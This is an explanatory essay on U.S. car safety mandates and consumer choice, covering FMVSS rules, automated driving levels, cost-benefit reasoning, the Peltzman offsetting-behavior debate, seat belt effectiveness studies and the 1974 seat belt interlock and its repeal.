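# Mandatory Safety Features in Cars: Consumer Choice, Regulation and Automated Driving

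## How vehicle safety rules limit what buyers may choose

Vehicle safety regulations determine what equipment a new car must have and how it must perform before it can be sold. In the United States, they cover seat belts, airbags, mirrors, brake hoses, steering columns and much else. Their purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces the country's vehicle safety standards, estimates that 36,640 people died in American traffic in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026).

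A mandate is a legal requirement that every new vehicle of a class have a feature or reach a level of performance. Buyers who would prefer a car that doesn't meet the requirement, because it is cheaper or interferes less with their driving, cannot buy one new. They can pay for the required equipment, buy a used car or go without a car.

### The Safety Act and its three tests

U.S. vehicle safety rules are based on the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* (the Safety Act). Road deaths had climbed through the 1950s and 1960s, and the bill passed the Senate 76-0 and the House 371-0, according to an account at the University of Delaware Library. President Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that a 1970 law gave NHTSA its present name and its own standing within the Department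 of Transportation.

Under the Act, the government issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which new vehicles must meet before they go on sale. Congress set the goal of protecting people against "unreasonable risk" of crashes and of death or injury in a crash, and it defined a standard as a minimum. The law therefore treats some risk as reasonable and does not require the safest car that engineers could build. Buyers may pay for more safety than the minimum, but they cannot choose a new car with less.

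Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards*, every standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms. This wording is almost unchanged since 1966. Makers need objective terms so that they can repeat the measurement in their own laboratories and know whether a car passes. Much of the argument in court has been over "practicable", and Erika Jones, then NHTSA's chief counsel, brought the decisions together in *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* (1988).

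Cost matters in setting safety rules, but less than safety does. The Senate committee behind the Act wrote that "safety shall be the overriding consideration", and a federal appeals court repeated the phrase in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that NHTSA was right to weigh costs as well as benefits. In 1972 one appeals court faulted a rule that held retreaded tires to many of the requirements for new ones, because existing retreads could not comply and NHTSA had not studied whether the rule might destroy the industry. The court also said the agency must consider hardship to customers as well as to makers. Another court held in the same year that NHTSA may demand technology that does not yet exist.

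The court decision most directly relevant to consumer choice, from 1979, held that a standard is practicable only if NHTSA knows that "motorists will avail themselves of the safety system." Public dislike can therefore weaken a standard as evidence that the equipment won't work in practice, but it doesn't give individual buyers a right to decline the equipment.

Buyers also cannot avoid a federal standard by shopping in another state. While the standard is in force, no state may keep a different one for the same aspect of performance, except for vehicles the state buys for its own use.

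### Certification, recalls and disconnected equipment

In the United States, the maker certifies that a car meets every applicable standard, and no government official approves the car before it reaches the dealer. Federal law prohibits selling a new car without that certificate or issuing one that the maker, using due care, has reason to know is false. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall if a vehicle fails a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk.

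NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 29.3 million vehicles recalled in 891 campaigns in 2025. Most campaigns concerned defects, but 242, covering 7.5 million vehicles, concerned failures to meet a federal standard. NHTSA lists only 16 of these 242 as influenced by the agency. Makers evidently report most of their own failures, though the number could also be low because NHTSA looks for few. Recalls also miss some cars. The average completion rate for vehicle recalls from 2024 was 73.4 percent, the highest in the eleven years that NHTSA charts.

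The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires type-approval, an official finding that a model meets the technical requirements, before a maker places new vehicles on the market. According to the German carmakers' association VDA, the data are checked by technical services, which are testing bodies that answer to the national approval authority. The regulation also introduced regular spot checks on approved vehicles and gave the European Commission a surveillance role. Ordinary buyers notice little difference between the European and American systems, since both keep non-complying cars out of showrooms. With unusual designs, however, an American maker may decide for itself to sell a feature that no standard addresses and risk a recall, while a European maker must satisfy an authority first.

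The American restriction applies to selling cars, and after the first retail purchase federal law no longer requires a car to comply with the standards. To address this gap, Congress added a second rule in October 1974, now the U.S. Code's *§30122. Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023). It prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a car carries to meet a standard. The rule doesn't cover owners, so a garage that disconnects a required device for a customer breaks federal law, but an owner who does the same job himself does not, although state law may forbid it.

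In a 2015 letter to a Florida Toyota dealership, NHTSA's chief counsel wrote that a garage is liable if it should have known that its work would disable a safety device, but that it has no duty to restore safety systems a crash has already damaged. Owners' freedom to disable these systems therefore depends on being able to do the work themselves, and it shrinks as the systems move into software that few owners can alter.

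### Four degrees of restriction

Safety rules differ a good deal in how much they take from the buyer. From mildest to harshest:

- Information only. The government tests cars and publishes the results, and people buy what they like. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), the federal safety ratings, works this way. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2025), a discussion draft, defines it as a program of comparative information to help buyers and encourage makers to improve. Ratings can still change what is on sale, if makers add equipment to earn a better score.
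- Equipment that every new car must have but that the driver may switch off. Speed assistance in European cars is an example. The buyer pays for the device either way and keeps control over its use.
- Equipment that the driver cannot switch off. A steering column built to a crash standard belongs here, and hardly anyone objects to it, because it does nothing until there is a crash. An interlock, a device that prevents a car from starting or moving until a condition is met, belongs here too. Drivers meet it on every trip.
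- A ban on a type of car. Lawmakers seldom write one openly. It tends to follow from a standard that a particular design cannot meet, as the retreaded tires could not. NHTSA may exempt a maker from standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, which is enough for a trial but far too few for a mass-market model.

An off switch is an obvious compromise, but every buyer still pays full price for the device, and the safety gain falls with each driver who turns it off.

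### Driver assistance and automated driving

The newest equipment does some or all of the driving, and how the law treats it depends heavily on who remains responsible. Driver assistance systems warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible for driving. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising.

Engineers use a finer scale from SAE International, a standards body. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its six levels, of which the first three, Levels 0 to 2, are driver assistance. Level 0 includes warnings and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. AEB counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Level 1 gives sustained help with one task, such as keeping a set distance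 from the car ahead. Level 2 combines such functions, for instance distance-keeping and lane centering, and the driver must supervise throughout.

A Level 3 car drives itself in certain places or traffic conditions, but the driver has to take over when the system reaches its limits. A few cars with Level 3 systems have been on sale since 2021. A Level 4 car needs no human within its operating area, and companies run Level 4 taxi services in cities including Phoenix and Los Angeles. Nobody has deployed a Level 5 car, which would drive itself anywhere.

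A mandate for driver assistance adds a device to an otherwise unchanged car. Automated driving raises the opposite problem, because many existing standards assume a human at the controls. Cars up to Level 3 still need a steering wheel and pedals. Level 4 cars may not need them, but most of those on the road have kept them and so conform to the standards.

### Arguments for and against mandates

The best argument for a mandate is external cost, the harm that a driver's choice imposes on people who had no part in it. A pedestrian benefits when a car brakes in time but has no say in whether the buyer pays for the braking equipment. The buyer's willingness to pay for a feature mainly reflects its benefit to the people in the car. The argument is strong for crash-avoidance equipment, which protects everyone nearby by helping to prevent crashes, but much weaker for equipment that protects only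 the car's occupants during a crash.

Supporters also argue that buyers know too little about risk or misjudge it. A fatal crash is unlikely for any one driver, and few buyers could estimate how much a given device would change that risk. But the first remedy for ignorance is information, and safety ratings provide it while restricting choice far less than a mandate does. To justify a mandate on this ground, supporters have to show that buyers choose badly even with good information and that regulators choose better. Regulators also make mistakes, for example by overlooking offsetting behavior, in which drivers take more risks because their cars are safer.

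It seems harder to answer the related point that the first buyer decides what equipment a car has for every later owner. If resale prices do not fully reflect the value of a safety device, the first buyer has too little reason to pay for it.

The remaining argument for mandates is that a device usually costs less per car when every car has it than when it is optional, because makers spread the development cost over more units and build one version instead of two. This helps buyers who wanted the device, but those who did not want it benefit only if it is worth more to them than the lower price.

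Opponents of mandates point out that drivers differ in how far they travel, which roads they use and how much money they can spare, while a standard is the same for all of them. Mandates also raise the price of new cars, so some buyers keep their old ones, which slows fleet turnover, the replacement of older cars by newer ones.

A safety standard may also freeze designs. In January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on "vestigial" standards, which may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose but still add cost or constrain innovation. It received nearly forty, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wrote that removing such requirements need not compromise safety. Carmakers have an interest in that view, but the agency's slowness lends it some support. The Congressional Research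 Service reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 the agency had issued six, all late. Repealing a standard requires the same kind of procedure as making one. The risk of freezing designs is greatest when a standard prescribes a particular part, since makers can still change the design when it sets a result and a test instead.

Some people would object to a mandate on grounds of liberty even if the device cost nothing. According to surveys that the Congressional Research Service cites, between a quarter and a third of people who own partly automated cars rarely use the optional automation. Some worry about safety or do not know how to use it, and some simply want to drive. When a device protects only the person who would refuse it, a mandate overrides an adult's decision about his or her own risk. The objection is much weaker when refusing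 the device endangers somebody else.

### A worked example

To compare lives saved with costs, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the dollar value of preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) that people weigh the risk of injury and death when they choose jobs and products. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,400 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $14 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

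As an illustration with round figures, suppose a device costs $1,000 and prevents 5 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur, half of them inside the car and half outside. The death rate is 1.2 per 100 million miles. One car covers 200,000 miles in its life and another covers 50,000.

| | 200,000 miles | 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the device | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |
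| Expected deaths prevented | 0.00012 | 0.00003 |
| Total gain at $14 million per life | $1,680 | $420 |
| Gain to people in the car | $840 | $210 |
| Total gain minus the $1,000 cost | +$680 | –$580 |

The buyer of the first car refuses the device because it costs $1,000 and is worth only $840 to them, although society as a whole would be $680 better off with it. A mandate puts the device in that car, but also in the second car, where it costs $580 more than the total gain. The total gain equals the cost when a car is driven about 119,000 miles.

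If new cars divided evenly between the two kinds, the average gain would be $1,050 and the mandate would pass a cost-benefit test by $50 a car, but half the cars would still carry equipment worth less than its price. In principle, a subsidy equal to the gain for outsiders would do better, because the first buyer would then accept the device and the second would still decline it. But the gain depends on how far the car is driven over its whole life, which nobody knows at the time of sale. A light driver may sell the car after five years to a heavy driver, for whom the device is useful.

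Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. If fitting the device to every car cut its cost to $400, its value would exceed its cost by $20 even in the second car. Location matters as much. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. At those rates, the device in the 200,000-mile car is worth $658 in Rhode Island and $2,226 in New Mexico, though a single federal standard covers both states.

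The example leaves out injuries, and including them would raise the gain, perhaps by a lot. It also leaves out discounting, which counts later benefits for less than immediate ones and would lower the gain. If the car covers its 200,000 miles evenly over 16 years, the $1,680 falls to about $1,320 at a discount rate of 3 percent a year and to about $990, just under the cost, at 7 percent. The example also omits repairs, damage to vehicles and false activation, when a safety system intervenes without any danger or violation.

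The official figures are close to the round ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has set the value at $14.2 million since March 20, 2026, for analyses that use 2025 as the base year. The death rate for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. At $14.2 million and the 2025 death rate, the device is worth $1,562 in the first car and about $390 in the second.

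NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, put the fatality rate for the first half of that year still lower, at 1.02, although the rate is usually higher in the second half. As roads become safer, each new device can prevent fewer deaths. Meanwhile, the official value of preventing a death has risen with prices and incomes from its 2012 level of $9.1 million.

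## The first federal standards and the dispute over whether they saved lives

The first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards took effect in 1968. They required new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a padded instrument panel and a windshield that resists penetration, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). These features protected occupants during a crash. The standards also required dual brakes, which help prevent crashes by keeping some braking power if one half of the system fails.

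Buyers did not have an entirely free choice even before the federal standards. Robertson (1977) points out in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that states were the first to require seat belts. Manufacturers had also fitted some of the other equipment before any federal rule. The standards therefore changed nothing for some buyers.

After 1968, the federal mandate made people pay for seat belts, but for most of the next two decades most people didn't wear them. Only 19 percent of Americans wore seat belts in 1985, according to the economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They cite earlier research in which many motorists judged that the time and bother of buckling up outweighed a small reduction in risk. States began to require people to wear belts only in the mid-1980s,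 starting with New York.

### Peltzman's argument

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths on American roads. He made the case in a journal article and a short book, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975).

Peltzman began with the engineering studies, which implied that yearly deaths would be 20 percent higher without the required devices, meaning that the devices should prevent one death in six. He thought this estimate too optimistic for two reasons. People were already demanding safer cars, so part of the gain would have come without regulation. The studies also assumed that people would drive a safer car exactly as they had driven the old one.

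Driving faster, following more closely and taking chances at intersections save time but make a crash more likely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, express this trade-off in a simple formula. Leaving aside income and the price of the device, a driver picks the speed s that maximizes V(s) − P(s) × L(s), where V is the value of getting there sooner, P is the chance of an injury crash and L is the driver's loss from the injury. A device that lowers L reduces the expected loss from each extra mile an hour, so the best speed rises and the driver takes part of the benefit as safety and part as a shorter trip.

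This is called offsetting behavior, and drivers don't have to be stupid or reckless to engage in it. The theory does not determine how large the response is. A driver might drive as before and get the full safety benefit, or speed up so much that the risk ends up higher than before.

Belts and padded panels don't protect people outside the car, who are exposed to the extra crashes if drivers respond by taking more risks. Suppose that of every 100 people killed in traffic, 80 are car occupants and 20 are pedestrians or motorcyclists. A new device cuts a car occupant's chance of dying in a given crash by 20 percent. If nobody changes how they drive, deaths fall to 84. If drivers take more risks and crashes of every kind rise by 19 percent, about 76 car occupants and 24 other people die, and the total is back at 100. In that case, mandating occupant protection would create an external cost,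 although mandates are usually defended as a way to reduce one.

Peltzman then tested whether anything like this had happened. The death rate had been falling for decades (by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, according to Maheshri and Winston), so a fall after 1968 would not have settled the question. Peltzman therefore estimated how the death rate had varied with economic and other variables before regulation, used that relationship to predict deaths without the standards, and compared the prediction with the actual deaths.

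Actual deaths roughly matched the prediction. Peltzman's most confident finding was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." Fewer car occupants had died than predicted, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had, and there were more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman inferred from this pattern that drivers had traded some of their new safety for speed, though he had not observed how anyone drove.

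Safety researchers found many faults in the work, while economists were far less critical. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, describes a conference at which forty professors of law and economics found no fault in it beyond the general limits of statistical analysis.

### The replies

Peltzman's prediction was only as reliable as the equation behind it, and he had little data. A national series gives one figure a year, and by 1975 the standards had been in force for at most seven years. In the early years, most cars on the road were older than the standards, so even a large benefit per car would have changed the national total only slightly, and an error of a few percent in the prediction could easily have hidden that change.

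In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), published with a reply from Peltzman, Joksch reconstructed Peltzman's equations and found them unstable. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. Peltzman's comparisons between places also disagreed with his comparisons over time. If Joksch was right, the equations could not support a forecast of what would have happened without regulation.

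Robertson disputed the claim that deaths had shifted to people outside the car. Motorcyclist deaths also depend on how many people ride and whether they wear helmets, so a rise in them is weak evidence that car drivers are driving more dangerously. When he changed Peltzman's model to account for which vehicles were involved, and dropped the proxy measures he considered distorting, he got the opposite result, that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrian deaths.

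Later economists tried to measure offsetting behavior better. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used time-series data and found some offset, but the engineering benefit of the devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data. He found that the safety legislation had done much to reduce deaths, and he saw little or no sign of an offset.

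In *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, a 1992 working paper that became a journal article the next year, Chirinko and Harper found an offset large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely. They expected required restraints, combined with the higher speed limits then under discussion, to reduce deaths only modestly. They also found that the mathematical form of the equation strongly affected the answer, which may be the most useful result of the exchange. By then, economists using similar national data had variously found a complete offset, a partial one and almost none.

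The low rate of belt use also seems to be a problem for Peltzman's claim of a complete offset, which requires drivers to have reacted strongly to the new equipment. Drivers who left the belt off got no protection from it and had no reason to speed up, and few drivers can have given much thought to their steering column. The equipment most likely to have saved lives by 1975 worked without the driver's help, and drivers had the least reason to respond to it.

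More direct evidence of the behavior comes from cases where drivers clearly notice the change. The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study of NASCAR racing, in which a required head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race increased. Winston and colleagues cite taxi drivers who followed the car in front more closely once they had antilock brakes, which prevent skidding and let the driver keep steering. Neither case is strong evidence about commuters in 1970, because racing drivers are paid to use added safety to go faster, and taxi drivers' income depends on quick trips.

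Peltzman later conceded much of the criticism of his method. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He stands by the theory, and notes that his critics mostly accept it and dispute only how strongly drivers respond. That is a fair account, but the size of the response is what matters to a regulator. An offset that cancels a tenth of the benefit hardly affects the case for a standard, while a full offset leaves only quicker trips for drivers and more danger for everyone else.

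### Testing the theory on individual drivers

National totals have another weakness, which Winston and colleagues tried to fix. If careful drivers are the first to buy safer cars, those cars will have fewer serious crashes even if the safety equipment has no effect. Researchers therefore need to know who bought the equipment and what happened to those people before and after they bought it.

The researchers surveyed drivers in Washington State and matched them with state accident records for 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were becoming more common but many buyers could still choose whether to get them. Of the 1,307 drivers in the sample, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. About half of the sample had been in an accident, so the researchers weighted the data to match the state's mix of accidents. To separate the effect of an airbag from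 the effect of the kind of person who buys one, they used insurance discounts and past ownership, which should influence the purchase but not the chance of a crash.

Married drivers were more likely to buy both devices, and those with some college education were more likely to buy airbags. Winston and colleagues took this as a sign that safety-conscious people bought the equipment. They found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had offset the safety benefit by driving faster or more aggressively.

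The data do not support such a firm conclusion. Before weighting, the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that an airbag reduced the chance of such an accident by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a reduction of about 69 percent to an increase of 29 percent, which is consistent with a large benefit, no effect or harm.

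Winston and colleagues also chose an odd benchmark. They report that NHTSA's engineers had expected early airbags to reduce injuries by 20 percent and deaths by up to 40 percent. Their own estimate for injuries matches the injury forecast, which would mean no offset. But in a footnote they compare it with 40 percent, as if that had been the forecast for injuries, and conclude that considerable offsetting was "clearly occurring." They concede in the same footnote that the estimate is too imprecise to rule much out.

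Their better argument is that even if drivers offset all the added safety by driving faster, the airbag would still benefit them, because they would reach their destinations sooner at no greater risk. Buyers who chose the airbag for themselves would have no reason to complain, but pedestrians would, because they share the road with the faster cars and gain nothing from the airbag.

### How much do seat belts reduce deaths?

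Twenty years later, two of the same economists, Maheshri and Winston, challenged most of the research on car safety. Their 2026 paper uses seat belts as its test case. Studies based on crash tests or police reports estimate that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent. Studies of the effects of state belt laws find smaller reductions, which Maheshri and Winston round to about 10 percent.

Their explanation is selection. A person's risk of dying on the road is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so researchers who rely on them can measure the chance of dying in a crash but not the chance of having one. Cautious people are more likely to buckle up, and when their caution prevents a crash, they don't appear in the data. If wearing a belt makes people drive less carefully, a comparison limited to people who crashed won't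 show the resulting increase in crashes.

In 1986 Leonard Evans compared belted and unbelted people riding in the same car, so that both had been through the same crash, and found that belts reduced deaths by 42 percent. Maheshri and Winston object that people who travel together but differ in their belt habits are an unusual group, and that the method ignores how often the car crashes. Both points are true, but neither gives much reason to doubt that a belt greatly improves a person's chance of surviving a crash.

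Changes in driving cannot easily explain the gap either. Suppose a belt reduces the chance of dying in a crash by 45 percent, as in the crash tests that Maheshri and Winston cite. For the wearer's overall risk to fall by only 10 percent, the wearer would have to crash 64 percent more often because of the belt. In the earlier example, a 19 percent increase in crashes was enough to cancel the belt's whole benefit.

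A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the two groups of studies measure different things. The crash studies estimate how much a belt helps the person wearing it, while the studies of state laws estimate how much deaths fall across a whole state. Some people in the state were already wearing belts and others ignored the law, so it could save only those who buckled up because of it.

If belts cut the wearer's risk by 45 percent and a law raises use from 50 to 70 percent, deaths among car occupants should fall by about 12 percent. If use rises only to 60 percent, they should fall by about 6 percent. The percentage fall is smaller still if the total includes pedestrians and motorcyclists. The three studies of state laws that Maheshri and Winston list, apart from Peltzman's, found reductions of between 4 and 9 percent. One would expect reductions of that size from a very effective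 belt and a moderately effective law.

Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies estimate different quantities, but they say that differences in context cannot explain the contrast. They may be partly right. Belt use rose from 19 percent in 1985 to about 68 percent in 1995. If the laws caused all of that increase, belts that are 45 percent effective should have reduced occupant deaths by about 24 percent, well above what the studies found. A 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, which used data on belt use as well as the dates of the laws, also found a smaller benefit than NHTSA assumed.

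Offsetting behavior is one possible reason. Cohen and Einav tested for it by checking whether deaths outside the car rose with belt use, and found no significant increase. A more important reason may be that the people who obey a new belt law tend to be careful drivers who would seldom have crashed, while the most dangerous drivers continue to drive without belts.

Maheshri and Winston also cite national figures. Belt use rose from roughly 70 percent in 2000 to 92 percent in 2023, an increase of about 30 percent, while deaths fell by only about 2 percent. The ratio is an elasticity of 0.07, meaning a 1 percent increase in belt use goes with a 0.07 percent fall in deaths. They regard this as circumstantial support for the lower estimates. They admit the comparison does not control for other factors, but say it is hard to think of other changes that could have hidden a much larger effect.

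One such change is that Americans drove much more. Deaths per 100 million miles fell about 18 percent, from 1.53 in 2000 to 1.26 in 2023. A belt that is 45 percent effective would have reduced occupant deaths by roughly 14 percent over the same period. This comparison doesn't prove the higher estimate either, because airbags and other equipment were also spreading and should have saved lives, while mobile phones and a large increase in motorcyclist deaths pushed the rate up.

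The choice of final year matters even more. Deaths fell from 41,025 in 2023 to 39,254 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), and to an estimated 36,640 in 2025. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* puts belt use at 91.9 percent in 2023 and 91.2 percent in 2024, so it did not rise as deaths fell. If belt use stayed at about that level in 2025, the same division for 2000 to 2025 gives an elasticity of about 0.4 instead of 0.07. Belts did not become six times as effective in two years, so the calculation cannot measure how well they work.

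Maheshri and Winston also argue that inflated estimates lead governments to impose mandates too early, and they make the same criticism of the federal rule on automatic emergency braking. They say legislators overlooked the burden of seat belts on people who disliked wearing them. In a 1984 Gallup poll, nearly two-thirds of respondents opposed belt laws. The objection about burden has some force against laws that make people buckle up, but much less against the 1968 standard, which left drivers free to ignore the belt. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that there is little evidence that many people today are worse off for wearing one.

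### NHTSA's estimate of lives saved

NHTSA's estimates of lives saved are far higher than any in Peltzman's tradition. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the agency credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, which was more than the number of people who died on American roads that year.

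NHTSA has to estimate how many lives safety equipment has saved, because nobody can count deaths that did not happen. It explained its method in a 2015 notice, for an earlier estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. The agency starts with actual deaths and the equipment in each vehicle, then uses its estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many people would have died without it. The effectiveness estimates come from statistical studies of production cars in real crashes, although Maheshri and Winston's table lists them under crash tests.

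If belts prevent 45 percent of deaths, then 1,000 people who died wearing them represent the 55 percent whom belts could not save, and about 818 others survived because of their belts. If belts prevent only 10 percent, the same 1,000 deaths imply just 111 survivors. The higher estimate therefore produces about seven times as many lives saved. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that belts account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved in the earlier estimate. That total is therefore sensitive to the assumed effectiveness of belts.

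For equipment that protects people during a crash, the method also assumes no offsetting behavior, meaning that drivers would have had the same crashes without the equipment. But people in a car with no belts, no airbags and a rigid steering column might well drive more carefully, and to that extent NHTSA's figure is too high.

The totals in the 2015 notice also include devices that makers fitted before the standards took effect and improvements that no standard required, such as belts that tighten in a crash. NHTSA's later cost-benefit study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), separates what makers did voluntarily from what they did because of the standards. The standards account for 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits. More than a third of the net benefit would therefore have come without the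 mandates, which supports Peltzman's point that people were already demanding safer cars.

Simons and colleagues put total benefits from 1968 to 2019 at $17.3 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the value of lost quality of life, and total costs at just over $1 trillion. The standards account for roughly $10 trillion of the net benefits, and their benefits are about 19 times their costs. If belts were only 10 percent effective and accounted for the same share of lives saved as in the earlier estimate, the benefits would fall by a little under half but would still be around ten times the costs. Costs would exceed benefits only if the offset were close to the one Peltzman claimed.

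The costs in the study include the price of the equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry its weight, but not the time and discomfort of wearing a belt. Because the figures are national totals, they cannot show how many buyers paid more for the equipment than it was worth to them.

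## Devices that can stop a car from being driven: the seat belt interlock and drunk-driving detection

In the early 1970s every new American car had seat belts, but only 12 to 15 percent of people wore them. NHTSA first wanted carmakers to install protection that worked without any action by the driver, mainly airbags. When the public and politicians reacted badly to the early systems, the agency turned to devices that pressured people to buckle up. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that Congress requested, describes what followed.

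From January 1, 1972, carmakers could choose between automatic protection in frontal crashes at up to 30 mph and a buzzer with a flashing light. Nearly all chose the buzzer. It ran for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear while the driver or the front passenger was unbelted. The sensor detected only whether the belt was out of its retractor, so owners permanently silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so that it could not retract.

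### How the interlock worked and how owners beat it

For the 1974 model year, NHTSA required an ignition interlock in new cars without automatic protection. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in front had put on their belts. The rule took effect on August 15, 1973, and the agency intended it as a stopgap until acceptable automatic systems arrived.

The interlock let the engine start only after front-seat occupants sat down and then latched their belts or pulled them out more than four inches. Sensors in the seats detected weight, and switches in the belts detected latching or pulling. A belt that was already buckled when the driver sat down did not count, so the two old tricks stopped working. Unbuckling on the road set off a warning but did not stop the engine.

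The interlock system had many faults. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the seat sensors could not distinguish a passenger from luggage or groceries, so the car would not start until the driver fastened the belt on that seat. A bypass button was meant to help when the interlock failed, but sometimes the button failed too. Drivers had to buckle up even to let the engine idle or to move the car a few feet. Carmakers had only about six months' notice to design the system.

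Some owners could defeat the interlock by unplugging a connector, and others could buy a device to do it. In February 1974 a New Jersey man received a letter addressed to new car owners, offering a "Belt-Mate" for $4.98 with no wiring needed. The letter complained about having to buckle up a briefcase or a bowling ball, and argued that owners, not Congress, should decide whether to wear a belt. The man sent it to his congressman in protest. Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, replied for NHTSA that the agency considered such sales "reprehensible" but had no power over what owners did after buying the car.

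### The effect on belt use

NHTSA had little evidence when it wrote the rule. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier study that the agency had funded, a 1973 comparison of rental cars by Cohen and Brown. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no device, 51 or 49 percent in cars with a buzzer, depending on the type, and 56 percent in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

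Rental cars were a poor test of a device that people wanted to disable, because few customers tamper with a car they will return the next day. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied privately owned 1972 cars and found no significant effect from the buzzer.

Better evidence came from observing people driving their own cars. In a 1975 study Robertson, who later criticized Peltzman's model, reported belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities. In 1974 cars with the interlock, 59 percent of drivers wore belts, against 28 percent in 1973 cars with the buzzer. The gap was widest for lap and shoulder belts worn together, at 48 percent against 7 percent. The buzzer had almost no effect, since 25 percent of drivers wore belts in 1972 cars that had it and 23 percent did in 1972 cars without it.

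NHTSA's observations in 19 cities gave a similar result, with belt use at 67 percent in 1974 cars and 28 percent in 1973 cars. Differences between buyers of the newest cars and other drivers are probably too small to explain a doubling from one model year to the next. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of dying by 45 percent, a rise in belt use from 28 to 59 percent should reduce deaths among these drivers by about 16 percent, provided the new wearers were typical drivers.

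NHTSA found that belt use in the 1974 cars later fell as more owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it. Even in Robertson's figures, 41 percent of drivers in cars with the interlock were not wearing belts.

### Repeal and the eight-second limit

In an interview for *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020), the law professor Jerry Mashaw said that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's removal of the Watergate special prosecutor in October 1973. Most people did not wear seat belts, so the interlock interfered with most buyers of cars that had it.

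A law of October 27, 1974, barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. It also let dealers disconnect the interlocks in cars already on the road, although it forbade them to disable other required safety equipment. NHTSA told Senator Thomas Eagleton in a letter that it had dropped the interlock requirement on October 29, a little over 14 months after it took effect. From February 24, 1975, every new car needed a light that came on for four to eight seconds and a sound of the same length if the driver was unbelted.

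Congress objected to the interlock as too intrusive and replaced it with an eight-second reminder, which drivers could ignore but buyers still had to pay for. The reminder had little effect on belt use. NHTSA fitted 818 rental cars in Phoenix with various reminders and watched drivers leave the airport. With the eight-second reminder, 13.1 percent wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent with no reminder. Most drivers buckle up only after starting the car, and many told interviewers that they had forgotten the chime by the time they had backed down the driveway. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the eight-second limit, which was still in force thirty years later.

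### Does an unbelted driver endanger only himself?

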